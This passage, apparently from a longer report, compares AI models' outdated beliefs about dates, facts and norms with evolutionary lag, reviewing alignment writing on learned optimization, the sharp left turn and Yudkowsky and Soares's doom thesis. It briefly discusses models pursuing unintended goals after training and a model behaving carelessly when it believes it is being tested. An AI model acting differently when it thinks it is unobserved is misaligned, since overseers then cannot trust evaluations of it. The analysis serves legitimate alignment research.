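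Developers can also check model-written data before training on it. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which checked data worked much better than unchecked data, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset. But *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that the benefit depends partly on the checker's bias. If the checker is an older model that treats late dates as unlikely, it may approve answers that do the same.

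A model could also learn to notice when several pieces of evidence come from one source. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained models to update their beliefs on new evidence but not on repetitions of old evidence. In a simulation where a model's predictions shaped its later inputs, this training reduced the growth of false confidence. The method addresses the double counting described in the lock-in hypothesis, but it needs a record of each claim's source, which most web pages lack.

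A developer can check a model's answers about dates and facts against a calendar or an official register. Answers about norms have to be checked differently, such as against surveys of what people think now, taken without a chatbot's help. Even then, some respondents will have formed their views partly by talking to earlier models.

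## Which parts of the comparison with evolution hold

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, have used evolution as a warning for almost twenty years. Their arguments are mostly about what a future AI system will want, and may not apply to outdated assumptions, which affect what a model expects.

### From taste buds to AI goals

Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) starts from the human taste for sugar and fat. The title comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who meant that people carry out responses that helped their ancestors reproduce, without working out what would help now. Yudkowsky writes that anyone whose real aim was to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. Similarly, a screwdriver doesn't reshape itself to fit a different screw, because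 its purpose exists only in the minds of the people who design and use it.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues applied this idea to machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training searches for weights that score well, and they argued that it could find a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Pursuing that goal might produce good scores during training and bad behaviour afterwards. Their example is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who plan for other things. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes how this could happen. Evolution first produced organisms with fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light. Later it produced animals with drives, such as hunger, which they had to find their own ways to satisfy.

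In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will give powerful AI systems preferences that nobody intended or could predict, much as nobody could have predicted ice cream from the conditions of early human life. They expect such systems to kill everyone. Yet an online supplement to the book, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, stresses how much selection differs from gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's weights. The results of selection have to fit into a genome of about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent adjusts billions of weights after every batch of text.

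Yudkowsky and Soares think this difference makes AI systems less likely to resemble people. Natural selection had few genes to work with, so the simplest way to make people seem friendly was to make some of them real friends. A model trained by gradient descent has room to store a vast number of friendly phrases instead. The supplement also advises readers to use only specific, narrow biological analogies, and to use them with care.

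### Wanting and expecting

A patient who learns that sugar is damaging his health may believe it completely and still want dessert. A model often responds better to correction. For example, some models named the right Vietnamese province every time when the question included a date. New information can correct a belief but usually leaves a drive in place, so whether it changes the behavior is a rough way to tell the two apart.

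By this test, many stale priors are beliefs. Even Gemini 3, which doubted the date despite everything Andrej Karpathy showed it, accepted it once it could search for itself. Verb tenses look more like habits. The small OLMo2 model could state the year given in its prompt and still use tenses that fit another year.

A model's habit, like a craving, can persist despite contrary knowledge, but only the craving leads to planning. A hungry person who finds the fridge empty goes to a shop, whereas a model that uses an outdated tense doesn't look for more chances to use it or object when an editor changes it.

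Stale priors are therefore poor evidence about drives. They show that training can leave responses that persist after someone tells the model the facts, and the alignment argument depends on this being possible. But the argument also depends on a model pursuing an unintended goal by whatever means it can find, and a model that gives outdated names, tenses and prices isn't doing that. The causes also differ, because a model names a former chief executive when it has learned its training text well and the company has since changed, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would expect trouble even if every learned fact stayed current.

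An outdated belief can also look like a bad drive. If a model takes the correct current date as a sign that it is being tested, it may act carelessly because it assumes nothing is at stake. Researchers could check this by giving the model convincing evidence that the situation is real. If the bad behaviour stopped, the belief would be the more likely cause, though the model might also behave better because it expected consequences.

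### Separate training runs

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks we can learn almost nothing about AI training from evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he points out that selection changes genes rather than training minds. The genes build a brain, which then learns from its surroundings. At two updates a second, which he considers conservative, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genes once.

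People today like ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding, which no prehistoric person could do. In Pope's terms, prehistoric and modern people are separate training runs of the same kind of learner on different data. Their different behavior is unsurprising, and it can't show how a single trained system would behave in new conditions.

His essay mainly argues against the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it safe. People who expect one cite how quickly human abilities grew compared with the pace of genetic change. Pope attributes that growth to culture, since people pass on some of what they learn, while other animals' learning is lost when they die. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn reached later generations, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

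AI developers have no such wasted learning to put to use, because they already use most of their computing power to train one large model. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps, a failure that other carmakers can learn nothing from.

Jan Kulveit's *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* disputes this history. Animals also pass on information outside their genes, through teaching, imitation, conditions in the womb, and structures such as beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. If animals could copy one another so well, the ability to pass on learning can't by itself explain why only humans advanced so quickly. Fire, symbolic language or some other change may have mattered more.

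Pope's conclusion depends on knowing what caused the human jump, and Kulveit thinks nobody does. One commenter replies that without symbolic language, the other channels carry little general knowledge. Kulveit answers that language is the kind of invention that could produce a sudden jump.

Pope also goes too far in denying that evolution provides any evidence. If people had turned out to care only about leaving descendants, that would have been mildly reassuring about AI training, so it must be at least mildly worrying that they don't.

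These replies don't refute his point about separate training runs, which is a good reason not to infer an AI system's drives from human ones. It is a much weaker objection to comparing evolutionary lag with stale priors, because developers do train a model in one environment, fix its weights, and then use it in another. The animals most like such a model are those that learn least, such as mayflies laying eggs or hares changing colour. People are a poorer match because they keep learning all their lives.

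### What training corresponds to

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) compares gradient descent to learning in the brain, because both act directly on the connections that produce behaviour. Natural selection can influence those connections only through genes. In the paper's example, a person who grows up where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to agree. The paper concludes that training data is a good guide to a model's eventual behaviour.

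This reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is about goals, but it also supports the case for lag in norms. The more closely a model follows its training text, the more closely it will follow the opinions of the years when people wrote it.

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, pairs the processes differently.

| In biology | In AI, according to Pope and Barnett and colleagues | In AI, according to Buckman |
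|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Search for better model designs and training settings | Training the weights |
| Learning during life | Training the weights | Use of examples and instructions in the prompt |

The comparison between prompts and plasticity follows Buckman's version of the evolution analogy. He argues that, under certain assumptions, selection on average changes a trait in the direction that raises fitness fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights in the corresponding direction, but calculates that direction much more efficiently.

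*The Darwinian mind of the machine* (Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, 2026) also treats training as evolution. The weakest part of its comparison is likening each adjustment of the weights to a small mutation. Mutations arise whether or not they help, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to move every weight.

The calculation of lag doesn't depend on which version is right, because it applies equally to selection, a brain or a training program.

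### Futures that nobody can foresee

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that evolution copes with unknown futures better than machine learning does. The paper builds on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they can't. Developers prepare for risk by collecting problems, adding the variations they can think of, then training one system and releasing it. The standard theory behind this approach assumes that conditions in use will match those in training.

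Evolution keeps producing different kinds of organism and discards those that fail. Lehman and colleagues think the survivors tend to be robust even to conditions their ancestors never met. Zebra mussels, for instance, travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s, spread rapidly and outcompeted native species. By contrast, Lehman and colleagues think it very ambitious to expect a self-driving system trained only in the United States to manage British roads.

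The mussels are a favourable example, because people notice the species that thrive in a new place and seldom hear of those that die on arrival. Island birds with no fear of rats did much worse, as did most of the populations that Pagel and colleagues simulated. Life as a whole survives unfamiliar conditions partly because whatever is poorly suited to them dies out, which doesn't help a particular population or someone who relies on a particular model.

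AI companies could imitate evolution by keeping varied models in use, so that some would handle a surprise well. But models from different companies may share weaknesses if they learned from the same web pages.

The passage of time is mostly a risk in Knight's sense, because developers know that people will use a model after its cutoff and can estimate for how long, though they can't foresee every event.

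### Where developers have an advantage

Developers can prepare a model for a change before it happens, which natural selection can't do for a population. They can add the date to the prompt, provide a search tool and train the model on examples in which the current date really is later than its training cutoff.

A developer can also tell a model its training cutoff, whereas a hare can't know which winters its coat suits. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the language models of 2024 to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their earlier lives but can't form lasting new memories. A person who knows they have this condition can keep a diary and doubt the feeling that no time has passed. A model that knows its cutoff can likewise allow for the time since then, though models often fail to mention the cutoff when it matters.

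Natural selection removes a harmful response by removing the animals that have it, but a developer can correct a model by changing its weights. Barnett and colleagues credit repeated corrections of this kind with making language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

But the harm from a model's mistakes falls on its users. A mayfly that lays her eggs on asphalt loses them, so selection automatically acts against that choice. A model may keep giving outdated advice until somebody notices the error and tells the developer.

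The last difference is that a model adapts to text, whereas an animal's ancestors had to survive in the world. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro call the training environment a static archive. A population eventually fits its conditions closely if they stay the same, but a model that fits its archive perfectly can still be out of date on the day training ends.

Text also has an advantage over ancestry because it can describe conditions that nobody has met yet. A model can read about planned elections, inflation and the fact that models have cutoffs.

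### Four predictions

Barnett and colleagues complain that the argument about drives makes no testable predictions about existing models. The comparison with stale priors does make some. But statisticians already attribute stale priors to distribution shift, meaning that the data a model receives in use differs from its training data. A successful prediction therefore supports the comparison with evolution only if it doesn't also follow from distribution shift.

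If models are like evolving populations, they should make the most errors where the world has changed fastest. The evidence broadly supports this, since models do worse on facts and software functions that have changed than on those that have not. But this is partly true by definition, because only a changed fact can be out of date. Performance also depends on how much coverage a subject gets, and models recall heads of state much better than athletes' details. Distribution shift predicts the main pattern equally well.

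If the comparison with evolution holds, the patterns repeated most often in training should be the hardest to change, just as the cues that used to be most reliable may trap animals most easily. The evidence for this is mixed. Models often give an old answer when it appears on many pages. But when they complete code, the surrounding program can matter more than how common each function is overall. In some 2024 experiments, passages that contradicted a model's answer also changed it more easily when the fact was permanent than when it was changeable. Statistics can explain the comparison's correct predictions at least as well, using how often each answer appears and in what context.

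Faster updating should shrink the lag but not eliminate it. The experiments with monthly training support this, and the release dates of commercial models are consistent with it if each release also has a later cutoff. Statisticians use the same formula to make the same prediction, and they can also calculate the best speed of learning for noisy data.

If the comparison with evolution holds, old traits should outlast the pressure that produced them. In a single deployed model they do so trivially, because nothing changes the weights. Across a series of models, the evidence is mixed. Student models trained on Gemini's answers still treated the date as doubtful after researchers removed the examples that mentioned a date. Counting those examples would not have predicted this, but a biologist used to tracing inheritance might have suspected that the trait came from the teacher model. The closest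 parallel is with culture, which Pope describes as one generation improving the training data of the next. However, skills acquired in training can disappear much faster than inherited traits usually do, as Qwen2.5-7B's skill in mathematics did when researchers trained it on new documents. Distribution shift alone predicts neither result, because it describes how two sets of data differ, not what further training preserves or erases.
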